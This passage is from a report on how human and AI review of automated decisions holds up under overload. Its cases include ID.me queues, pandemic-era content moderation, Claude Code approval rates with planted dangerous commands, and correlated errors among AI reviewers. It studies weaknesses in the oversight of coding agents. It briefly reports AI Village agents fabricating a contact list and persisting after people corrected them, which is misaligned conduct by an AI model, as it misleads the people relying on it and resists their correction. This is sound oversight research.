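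It's hard to tell how many honest people gave up. In July 2020, before the long waits that the committees documented, Florida told about 52,000 claimants whose applications it had marked as possibly fraudulent that they could verify themselves through ID.me. Only about 26% tried, and 86% of those succeeded. Many of the other 74% were probably criminals, and ID.me's letter seems to imply that most were, but that group would also include any honest people who missed the message or could not manage the process.

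ID.me said it regretted the long waits, which were "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud", Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The committees had no confidence in the company's view of fraud. Its chief executive had claimed that the country lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims, nearly ten times the potential fraud that the Labor Department's inspector general had found, and ID.me could not explain how it reached the figure. He denied using claims about fraud to win business, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Fraud could still have lengthened the queue even though the national total was exaggerated, because a criminal with someone else's driving licence should fail the selfie check and go to a referee. ID.me could settle the point by publishing how many people the referees turned away.

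The company's explanation also omits how much warning it had. It signed its first state in June 2020 and added others over the following months, so it knew roughly how many applicants were coming. In April 2021, it told the federal tax agency, which was considering its services, that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". Waits on a single day can be shorter than the month's average, but that figure was a poor guide for an agency about to send more people into the queue. The committees' findings and ID.me's letter don't give the date when waits returned to normal.

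States paid ID.me only for people who passed. The company says this gives it a reason to help honest applicants succeed. That is true, but it also gives the company a reason to approve doubtful applicants, and that reason gets stronger when thousands are waiting. There is no evidence either way on whether referees approved people without properly checking them.

This is the closest of the three cases to a modern deferral system, because software that had learned to compare faces handled most people and passed the rest to a human. There is no sign that the software became less certain during the crisis, and the queue could have formed at an unchanged deferral rate because far more people applied. A shared shock that also raised the deferral rate would be worse. A better model would not necessarily help. If a company's software in 2026 could verify 99% of applicants, the company would probably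 employ far fewer referees, and the next surge could overwhelm them just as easily.

### When the moderators went home

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent their content reviewers home to protect them from COVID-19. Utilisation rose because fewer people were available to do the work, not because the software's confidence had suddenly dropped. Some reviewers who could work from home could not do all of their work there. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, said that graphic material was very hard to review at home with family members around (NDTV, 2020).

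YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to decide whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes the choice the company faced when it had fewer reviewers. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or it could let the software remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them broke no rules. YouTube chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular.

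| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | over 11 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

MyJoyOnline reported the removal totals, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the numbers of appeals and reinstatements. Removals for violent extremism rose even faster, from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

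The company removed about 5 million more videos than in the previous quarter and reinstated 120,000 more, so the extra reinstatements equal a little over 2% of the extra removals. That figure leaves out mistakes nobody appealed, and fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. If one in twenty of the unappealed removals was wrong, more than 500,000 mistakes went uncorrected. But it would be wrong to apply the 50% to all 11 million removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

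YouTube says that its reviewers ordinarily clear millions of videos each quarter that its software has flagged, so with far fewer reviewers, many such videos may have been removed by mistake. But the company may have restricted automatic removal to videos its software flagged with the most confidence, and it hasn't published the figures that would settle this. At least a wrong removal often did little harm, since 42% of the videos removed that quarter had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

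To limit the damage, YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals and usually gave no strike (a penalty against the channel) for a video that no person had reviewed. Reviewers could then concentrate on the 325,000 cases in which the owner objected. This arrangement lets the person who knows the video best decide which cases deserve attention. It doesn't help when the software wrongly leaves a harmful video online, because the people harmed by the video don't get a notice inviting them to appeal.

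Facebook lost some of this protection. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, says that the company could not always offer appeals between April and June. Users could still say that they disagreed, and the company reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts. But because appeals were not always available, a fall in their number is not a measure of accuracy. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised Facebook's approach and argued that automated moderation needs human supervision and a way for users to contest removals, because software often misunderstands context.

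Facebook's results also varied by type of content. It acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the spring quarter, up from 9.6 million in the winter, an increase Rosen credits to better detection software in several languages. For suicide and self-injury, where the company relied heavily on people, the number fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. So Facebook in effect had two overflow rules, letting software decide on some types of content and leaving other posts up until a person could review them.

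The loss of reviewers can't explain all of the decline in action on self-injury, though. The figure had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the fall came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March. Facebook also stopped measuring how often people saw violent posts and adult nudity, so that it could spend its limited capacity on removing harmful posts. That was reasonable, but it meant nobody could tell how well the emergency arrangement was working.

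By August 2020, Facebook had many reviewers working from home and a few back in its offices, while YouTube was still waiting for people to return. Both had run with reduced review for about five months. YouGov later reported that YouTube was bringing human moderators back.

The moderation figures are the best available evidence of what happens when a large company lets its software decide. They are too favourable as a guide to AI systems in a crisis, because much of what people posted in 2020 resembled earlier posts, while the cases that an AI system defers because conditions are strange would not be so familiar. Mistakes were also easier to undo, since YouTube could restore a video with a click, which a company can't do with a database that a coding agent has deleted. But the figures are probably too harsh on the models of 2026, which are much better than the classifiers of 2020, so the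 share of successful appeals is unlikely to be the same.

### Waiting compared with machine decisions

| | UK flight plans | ID.me | YouTube and Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for people | all new plans and changes | 10–15% of applicants | flagged posts and appeals |
| Human capacity against demand | about 60 plans an hour against up to 800 | unpublished, but waits averaged four hours or more in 14 states | unpublished, but much lower than usual |
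| Overflow rule | wait on the ground | wait online | the machine decides, or the post stays up |
| Who bore most of the cost | passengers and airlines | unemployed people | people who posted or saw the content |
| Recovery | six hours for the system, about a week for travellers | no published date | still incomplete after five months |

NATS and ID.me made people wait mainly because their software had no acceptable answer. An aircraft could not safely take off on a plan that nobody had processed, and ID.me could not vouch for a person whose face it had failed to match. YouTube's software had an answer for every video, and the company could reverse it, as in the congestion model built for content moderation. Many AI agents don't reliably have an acceptable answer or a way to reverse it. A coding agent that stops to ask which of two things its user meant may have only a guess, and the action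 that follows may be permanent.

It's harder to compare how much harm the two approaches did, because waits are easier to observe than wrong decisions. Passengers knew how late they were, ID.me logged the hours, and both cases led to an official investigation. When software wrongly removes a video, the mistake is counted only if the owner appeals and a reviewer agrees. So the longer list of documented harms from waiting doesn't prove that machine decisions did less damage.

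There is also no measure of how carefully people worked in any of the three emergencies. Staff at NATS may have made typing errors that caused no accident, ID.me's referees may have rushed, and the reviewers who granted half of YouTube's appeals may have been too lenient or too strict.

The organisation that decided how many people to keep ready bore only a small part of the loss. NATS's penalty was about 2% of the estimated total. When an applicant gave up, ID.me lost a fee, while the applicant could lose weeks of benefits. The people who made the videos bore the effects of YouTube's mistakes, much as firefighters and other drivers bore the effects of Waymo's overload. NATS's estimate for 200 extra staff suggests that a full human backup can be a poor investment even when everyone's losses are counted. But a company that bears 2% of the loss would also turn down much cheaper precautions,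 such as training the staff at Prestwick or calling the manufacturer in the first hour.

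## How reviewers behave under everyday load

There are better records of how carefully people check their cases on ordinary working days than during those emergencies, because software companies log approvals, refusals and comments, and occasionally test reviewers with a request that nobody should approve. The evidence here comes from programmers who supervise coding agents or review changes to shared code.

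### Ninety-seven approvals in every hundred

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in circulation by March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts the figure at 97%.

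Refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have grown less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The two figures may also cover different users and kinds of prompt, so they don't establish a trend.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. Users can approve commands in advance by writing rules that tell the agent not to ask about them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules with much the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

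Yet users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan is short, readable and easy to change at that point. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Someone who has read the plan has some reason to approve the later commands without checking each one closely, as long as the agent sticks to the plan. Many of the rejections probably happened only because the user wanted something different, so the 39% figure does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

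### Three reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. Each of these reviewers refuses exactly 20.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| Catches half of the harmful requests | 98% | 10 | 10 |
| Refuses 20 at random | 98% | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average |

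The random reviewer has a 2% chance of refusing each harmful request, so on average they refuse 0.4 harmful requests out of 20. A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell this reviewer from the perfect one.

The approval rate does limit how many harmful requests a reviewer can have caught. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and the reviewer refused only 30, at least 20 harmful ones got through. But the manager can use this limit only if they know how many requests were harmful, and nobody outside Anthropic has a good estimate of that for permission prompts. If only 3% of prompts should be refused, a flawless user would approve 97%.

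Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click through by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone is poor evidence, since the company also says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The company has better evidence from an experiment.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, and they answered permission prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

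Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

A person who refused 3% of all prompts at random, the overall refusal rate among ordinary users, would also refuse 3% of the dangerous ones. Early in a session, the testers did much better, so some of them were reading. After 50 prompts, they did only slightly better than chance. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 14% of everything, refusing 14% of the planted commands would show no judgement.

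The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than a programmer working on a real project. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was an obvious one. The decline over the session could partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly may get through more. The decline goes in the same direction as the simulated fatigue curves, but even early in a session the testers did worse than Turan's imaginary reviewer at his most tired.

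Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It was replacing permission prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action, and it reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check stopped 800 commands that people had approved and allowed six that people had stopped. Even allowing for ordinary doubts about the setup, the human result is poor. If real users were four times as careful as the testers, they would still approve nearly half of the dangerous commands.

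A second comparison is much weaker because users choose their own mode. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. Some users will keep manual approval for their most delicate work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems, and that would raise the manual figure even if they reviewed every command well.

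### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People give an AI agent more freedom as they get used to it. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, users also interrupt the agent more often, from about 5% of turns to 9%.

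So experienced users check fewer steps beforehand and intervene more often during the work. This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, since someone who has watched an agent run the same test command 300 times learns little from a prompt about the 301st. The pattern could also arise partly because people who distrust the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding-agent sessions, also shows that users often intervene. They interrupted the agent or pushed back against its response on 50.2% of prompts. Pushback was common even in "vibe coding", where the user leaves all of the code-writing to the agent. But per thousand added lines, vibe-coded changes introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities as code that people wrote alone. People object when they can see that an agent is doing the wrong thing, and vulnerabilities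 are hard to see because they usually look like working code.

Stepping in during the work also can't fully replace approval, because it can't bring back a deleted database and it requires someone to be watching. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen for that long in case they need to object.

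### A company that tripled its code

Code review is closer to the work of the bank's analysts than answering permission prompts is, because the reviewer has to study a whole case instead of making a small decision. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague is supposed to read it before it is added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which about doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. The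 median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
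| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The total number of pull requests that people commented on rose. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently kept up their usual level of visible scrutiny and handled the growth by approving more pull requests without comment. Software handled much of the rest. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

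Overall waiting times don't fully show this. He and colleagues found that the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to completion at the 2025 peak, and that this threshold then fell. For pull requests with a commented human review, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Changes that received this kind of review still took longer than before, and the overall threshold fell because more changes skipped it.

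This evidence comes from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on what its developers could spend on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and its findings are less dramatic. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use got a human review, and that share barely changed. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also declined.

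### What flat merge and revert rates can establish

He and colleagues found that merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat while review declined. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something broke. If review had been catching many faults, one might expect reverts to rise as more faults got through.

The merge rate has the weakness of every approval rate and is hardly evidence of how carefully people reviewed. It fell from 91% to 85% while the share of pull requests with a commented review nearly halved, so someone who judged by refusals alone would conclude that reviewers had become stricter. Some pull requests also go unmerged because their authors abandon them, which has nothing to do with review.

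Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after approval. Their share of all pull requests declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. It is weak evidence on whether careful human review was useful, because the expected effect of having less of it is small. Suppose a commented review catches 60% of serious faults and a silent approval catches none. Cutting commented reviews from 39% to 21% of pull requests would then raise the number of faults that escape per pull request by only 14%. If the AI reviewers each caught one fault in five, their wider coverage would cancel that increase. A revert count also misses faults that developers repair in some other way or haven't noticed yet, so it could easily fail to show a 14% rise.

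If the rate of escaped faults per change stays the same, 3.1 times as many pull requests means 3.1 times as many faults for somebody to deal with. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 at the usage levels of April 2026. Bug fixes increased by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for new features. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes unusually often in the following week or two and found no clear sign of it, but they could match fixes to earlier changes only by author and repository.

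They found that AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means that developers seldom used AI to write changes that undo earlier ones. This is not evidence that AI-written code was less likely to need undoing.

### Telling justified approval from rubber-stamping

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy says. To check whether they are, it proposes looking at evidence such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, the quality of a sample of reviews, and whether reviewers notice planted mistakes.

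Planted errors are the most direct test of a reviewer, because the organisation knows the right answer. A few are enough to distinguish a good reviewer from one who approves almost everything. Given five planted errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will catch at least two more than 99% of the time, while one who refuses 2% of cases at random will catch at least two less than once in 200 tries. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 60% takes about a hundred planted errors. The organisation also has to plant harmless cases, or record refusals of real ones, so that a reviewer who refuses everything doesn't get a perfect score. It must also block the planted actions from being carried out, in case a reviewer approves one.

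Checking a random sample of past approvals is a poor way to measure how well reviewers catch errors when errors are rare. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 20 defects among 1,000 items. A sample of 100 contains about two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The example is about AI models that grade code, but the same arithmetic applies to people. Jarmak also notes that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, so a second reviewer's agreement doesn't prove that either reviewer examined the items.

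Nobody reads a 61-line change in two seconds, so a very short time on a case can rule out an examination. A long time can't confirm one, because the reviewer may have left the window open and stepped away. Comparing the times within a reviewer's own work is more useful. A person who is examining cases should spend longer on the risky ones, while a person who is rubber-stamping probably spends about the same on all of them. The time until a change merges is a bad substitute for time per case. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than comparable ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agent-written changes merged faster than human ones, possibly because they were smaller and simpler, even though those from four of the five agents drew more comments.

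Written reasons show what a reviewer looked at if they mention something particular to the case. "The new payee is the hotel she booked last month" does this, but "Looks good" doesn't, because it could be written about any request. A missing reason is weaker evidence, since a reviewer may read carefully, find no fault and approve without comment. Reviewers can also have an AI write their reasons, which are then evidence about the AI rather than the reviewer.

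No single measure of reviewers' work is safe to rely on. Once reviewers know that their manager watches a measure, they can easily fake good results on it, unless it tests whether they catch planted errors. But each planted error takes as long to review as a real case, which matters little on an ordinary day but displaces a real case during an overload.

### From a busy year to a bad hour

The software company had ten months to absorb a doubling of work per reviewer. It found more reviewers, bought automated ones and decided which changes could skip human review. In the invented examples, utilisation jumps to between 7 and 11 within an hour, so an organisation in an emergency would have to make those choices the same afternoon or in advance.

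Familiarity matters as much as volume. A programmer who approves a command in one second may be right to, because she has seen it hundreds of times and knows what it does. In a crisis, the command or the system it acts on may have changed, and the same one-second approval becomes a rubber stamp. A good score on planted errors in an ordinary month therefore doesn't show that a reviewer would do well in an emergency, unless some of the planted cases are as unfamiliar as those an emergency would bring.

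An obvious emergency could also make reviewers more careful for a while. Users who accept 97% of commands reject 39% of plans, so they can evidently look more closely when a request looks different and seems to deserve it. But the testers' decline after 50 prompts makes it doubtful that the extra care would last through a long queue.

Automated approval still has this problem, because it also defers to people at some point. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual prompts after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Engineers repairing a failing system restart servers, delete corrupted files and roll back databases, the kinds of action auto mode is designed to block. During a crisis, many sessions could therefore return to manual approval at once, sending prompts to people who are no longer used to answering them.

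## Designs and rules for overload, and how far they have been tested

When Claude Code's auto mode falls back on manual prompts, the user must have attention to spare. Most proposals for handling overload are meant to protect that attention by sending people fewer cases or finding more people. Few include a test at the load a crisis would bring.

### A budget for each reviewer

Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide how much review work one person can sustain in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organisation would then track how long cases have been waiting, how much time people spend on each one and what share of planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers.

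Capped deferral also limits the reviewers' work, but it lets the machine decide the cases above the cap. A budget that pauses the agent is safer wherever stopping is safe, because a paused agent makes no unreviewed decisions.

The recommendation comes without trial results. Turan's simulation supports having some limit, since the tired reviewer let more danger through when the guard deferred everything, but its curve is assumed, so an organisation can't use it to decide where to set the limit. Jarmak describes a 2025 experiment that compared oversight of everything with oversight of selected cases. With false alarms allowed on 1% of harmless cases, selection raised the detection rate by about 15%. This is a good reason to choose cases carefully, but the experiment doesn't show what to do when there are still too many cases after selection.

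In the shock that hit the 36 reviewers, each of the 500 systems deferred 9.6 cases an hour. The team could have kept up with only 75 systems, so the organisation would have had to pause the other 425. Few organisations could call 85% of their systems low-priority, especially on the day of an earthquake, so somebody has to rank all the systems beforehand, including the important ones.

Pausing can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. If 425 systems resume together, their postponed questions reach reviewers all at once. Engineers can deal with the first problem by saving states that an agent can safely return to, and managers with the second by restarting the agents in small groups.

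The lack of authority over other people's agents is harder to fix. Reid and colleagues propose the budget for agents that a single organisation governs. A bank can pause its own agents but not those of its customers and suppliers, whose requests will keep coming.

### Refusing when the wait is too long

*SARC* makes refusal depend on the queue. The system denies an action if

W_q > τ_rev

where W_q is the expected wait for a reviewer, calculated with Erlang's formula, and τ_rev is the time in which somebody could undo the action without growing cost. The argument for refusal is that the alternative defeats itself. If a system allowed every action that nobody reviewed in time, the need for approval would disappear whenever enough requests arrived together.

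In a simulation to test the framework, an agent handled 1,000 purchase orders in each of 50 runs. Orders above €50,000 and orders from new suppliers went to two reviewers, who averaged six minutes per case. No order above the limit went through without approval. But the reviewers were busy only 42% of the time, which implies an expected wait of about 77 seconds. The result is therefore almost no evidence about refusal under overload.

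The simulated company was closer to long delays than this suggests. It would reach a utilisation of 0.79 before requests doubled, and at that level the expected wait with two reviewers is 600 seconds, the time limit in *SARC*'s worked example. About a third of requests would then wait longer than 600 seconds, which the average does not show. A designer should therefore compare τ_rev with a wait that nearly all cases stay below. Above a utilisation of 1, where Erlang's formula fails, the system has to estimate the wait from the backlog.

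New suppliers accounted for 13.5% of the simulated orders. If an earthquake closed the usual suppliers and that share rose to 60%, utilisation would be about 1.6, and the system would refuse roughly two in five of the orders that needed review. Some of them might be for drinking water or generators. The condition does not account for how long people can do without an order, because τ_rev measures only how long they can undo it.

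*SARC* suggests telling the agent about the limits in advance, so that it proposes fewer orders that need approval. It argues that when the queue is saturated, halving the requests this way helps more than adding staff. That seems right for an ordinary busy week, but after the earthquake the agent would have no familiar supplier to choose instead. A better answer is to give each type of action its own default, based on the harms of acting and of doing nothing.

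### A payment, a car and a medical alert

A hospital system might monitor patients' readings for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and send uncertain cases to a nurse to check before it alerts a doctor. Refusal has a very different effect here than at a bank or a dark traffic signal.

| | What refusal does | Harm if refusal is wrong | Harm if permission is wrong | Default that probably does less harm |
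|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new payee | The money stays in the account | An honest customer goes without | A fraud victim rarely gets the money back | Refuse large payments and allow small ones |
| Car at a dark signal | The car stays where it is | It blocks the road, perhaps for an ambulance | It may drive into cross traffic | Pull over, out of the traffic lane |
| Possible sepsis alert | The doctor hears nothing | A patient may die untreated | A doctor makes a needless visit | Send the alert, marked as unchecked |

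A single rule for all unreviewed payments would be wrong for many of them, because the better choice also depends on the size of the payment. In the Pix simulation, wrongly blocking a payment costs 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. If a fraud victim loses the whole amount, refusing a payment of 5,000 reais does less harm than allowing it once the chance of fraud passes about 3%. For a payment of 50 reais, the threshold is about 50%.

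Sending every medical alert to doctors also becomes unsafe when there are too many. If four doctors each need ten minutes per visit, they can make 24 visits an hour. If a hospital sends them 300 unchecked alerts, it moves the overload from the nurses to the doctors, who may start ignoring alerts if most turn out to be false. Sending the 24 most worrying alerts first would be better, as long as the system's ranking is still somewhat accurate.

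The car's best default depends on its surroundings. Pulling over works on a wide street but not in a tunnel or in the middle of a junction, so the car has to choose a place to wait before it requests human review.

### One answer for many cases

When many cases raise the same question, a reviewer could also answer it once. Software would group the waiting cases by their reason for deferral and apply the reviewer's answer to the whole group until a set expiry time. Engineers already group alarms that have the same cause, and Waymo's blackout message does much the same for its cars. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search and cluster agents' records to make them readable. Such tools could group the waiting cases too, but they would have to work much faster during a surge.

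A wrong shared answer can be hard to withdraw. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file named after the list, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. In a crisis, a mistaken ruling on a relief fund could spread in the same way and persist after people had corrected it.

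Reid and colleagues propose recording who created each shared item and on what evidence, and rechecking such items periodically. A reviewer should also examine some of the cases individually. Suppose 15 of the 300 payments to the relief fund are exceptions, such as payments from hijacked accounts. A random sample of 30 would have an 80% chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample would add five hours to the analyst's investigation of the fund, which is still far less work than reviewing every payment.

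### Reserve staff and drills

Reserve reviewers help much more after a shock than during it. Suppose another 36 people join the original team two hours into the four-hour shock. They examine 1,440 cases before it ends, so the backlog at that point is 14,880 instead of 16,320. If they stay, the team's spare capacity rises from 120 cases an hour to 840, and it clears the backlog in about 18 hours instead of 136. Even if the reserves worked at half the speed of the regular staff, as the students did compared with the professional operators at 20 alarms, recovery would take about 33 hours.

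This makes a small reserve a better investment than one might expect from NATS's estimate for a full manual backup. An organisation doesn't need enough people to cover the peak, and those who normally do other work cost little until it calls them in. They have to be available, so it helps if they are in another region that the same earthquake wouldn't affect, though this wouldn't help in a worldwide cyberattack.

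Reserves also lose their skills if they never review anything. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some decisions for people even when an AI system could make them, so that reviewers stay in practice. Their tests with planted errors can also include past near misses, to measure how much more people find when they have enough time than reviewers catch under their normal load.

A crisis drill would need to go further, with several times the normal volume, unfamiliar cases and some staff told to stay away. If the 36 reviewers stopped real work for an hour to take part, about 600 cases would build up, and the team would need five hours to clear them. A company could avoid most of this backlog by drilling one shift at a time. Drills can't reproduce fear or exhaustion, but they can reveal simpler failures. At NATS, a single exercise would have shown that nobody at Prestwick knew how to enter a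 full flight plan.

### Charging for reviewers' time

*Flow-by-Flow* would ration reviewers' time before the cases arrive. The proposal is for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody can submit and AI makes submissions cheap to produce. Let V be the number of submissions, L the review time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. Careful review of everything is possible only if

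V × L ≤ C

An office would estimate L from features a computer can count, such as pages, patent claims and cited references, and charge more for submissions with a higher L. It would also cap the total load it admits and offer anyone above the cap another route, such as a long wait tied to their identity. The office could decide whether to admit a submission without judging its content.

The argument is about load that grows over years. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth has a more lasting benefit. In a simulation with assumed parameters, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the design's effect on load faded within about six years.

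*Flow-by-Flow* cites some evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. When promotions reduced the hours patent examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average. Limits on submissions also exist, such as the research repository arXiv's 2026 restriction of two a month per submitter.

A monthly allowance, however, doesn't prevent a surge of requests in a single afternoon, and an hourly one is too strict for ordinary hours. To keep 500 systems within 720 cases an hour, the allowance would have to be one case per system, which about a third of the systems would exceed in any ordinary hour. A price that rises as the queue grows works better. It acts like the shadow price in capped deferral and has the same weakness, since a system that can't afford a review has to proceed without one.

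Charging money also favours those who can pay. *Flow-by-Flow* replies that a price excludes nobody and that rich submitters at least pay for the attention they use. That is reasonable for patent applicants, who can usually wait, but much less so for a family waiting for someone to check its shelter payment. A charge within one company seems more promising, because it would give the team that builds an agent a reason to stop its needless questions long before a crisis.

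### AI systems as first reviewers

AI is the obvious source of extra review capacity, because a company can start a thousand copies of a model far faster than it can train one analyst. The 36 reviewers could keep up during the shock only if a first-line AI reviewer settled 85% of the deferred cases by itself.

How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If each model misses a share m of the bad cases, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

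m² + r · m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 9%. If the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, both will miss 19.5%. If r is 1, both will miss the same 30%, and the second review catches nothing new. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code review comes close to this when the reviewer belongs to the same model family as the author. The two share training data, and without a written specification the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

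Different models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated the weaker ones because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve.

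*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation must come from the questions, since an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster. The studies also mostly tested older models on exam questions and forecasts, which are quite different from reviewing a case.

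Newer tests of actual review are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could check whether AI agents' work met specific written requirements. Each score is the average of a model's accuracy on requirements the work met and its accuracy on those the work failed. The best models scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on records of coding work, about the same as human annotators. The mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, so a second model could have corrected many of them. The mistakes were still related, since those of two reviewers who each erred on a random tenth of the cases would overlap by about 5%.

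In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song worked alone and could not verify the origin of some of the records.

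Human reviewers may do worse than an AI reviewer, as they did in Anthropic's trial with planted dangerous commands. But those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the cases that systems defer in a crisis are ones that at least one model has already found doubtful. These cases are likely to be unfamiliar to a second model with similar training too. If the second model detects this, it passes them on to people and the queue stays almost as long; if not, it settles them with too much confidence. High accuracy on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of how many deferred cases an AI reviewer could safely settle after an earthquake.

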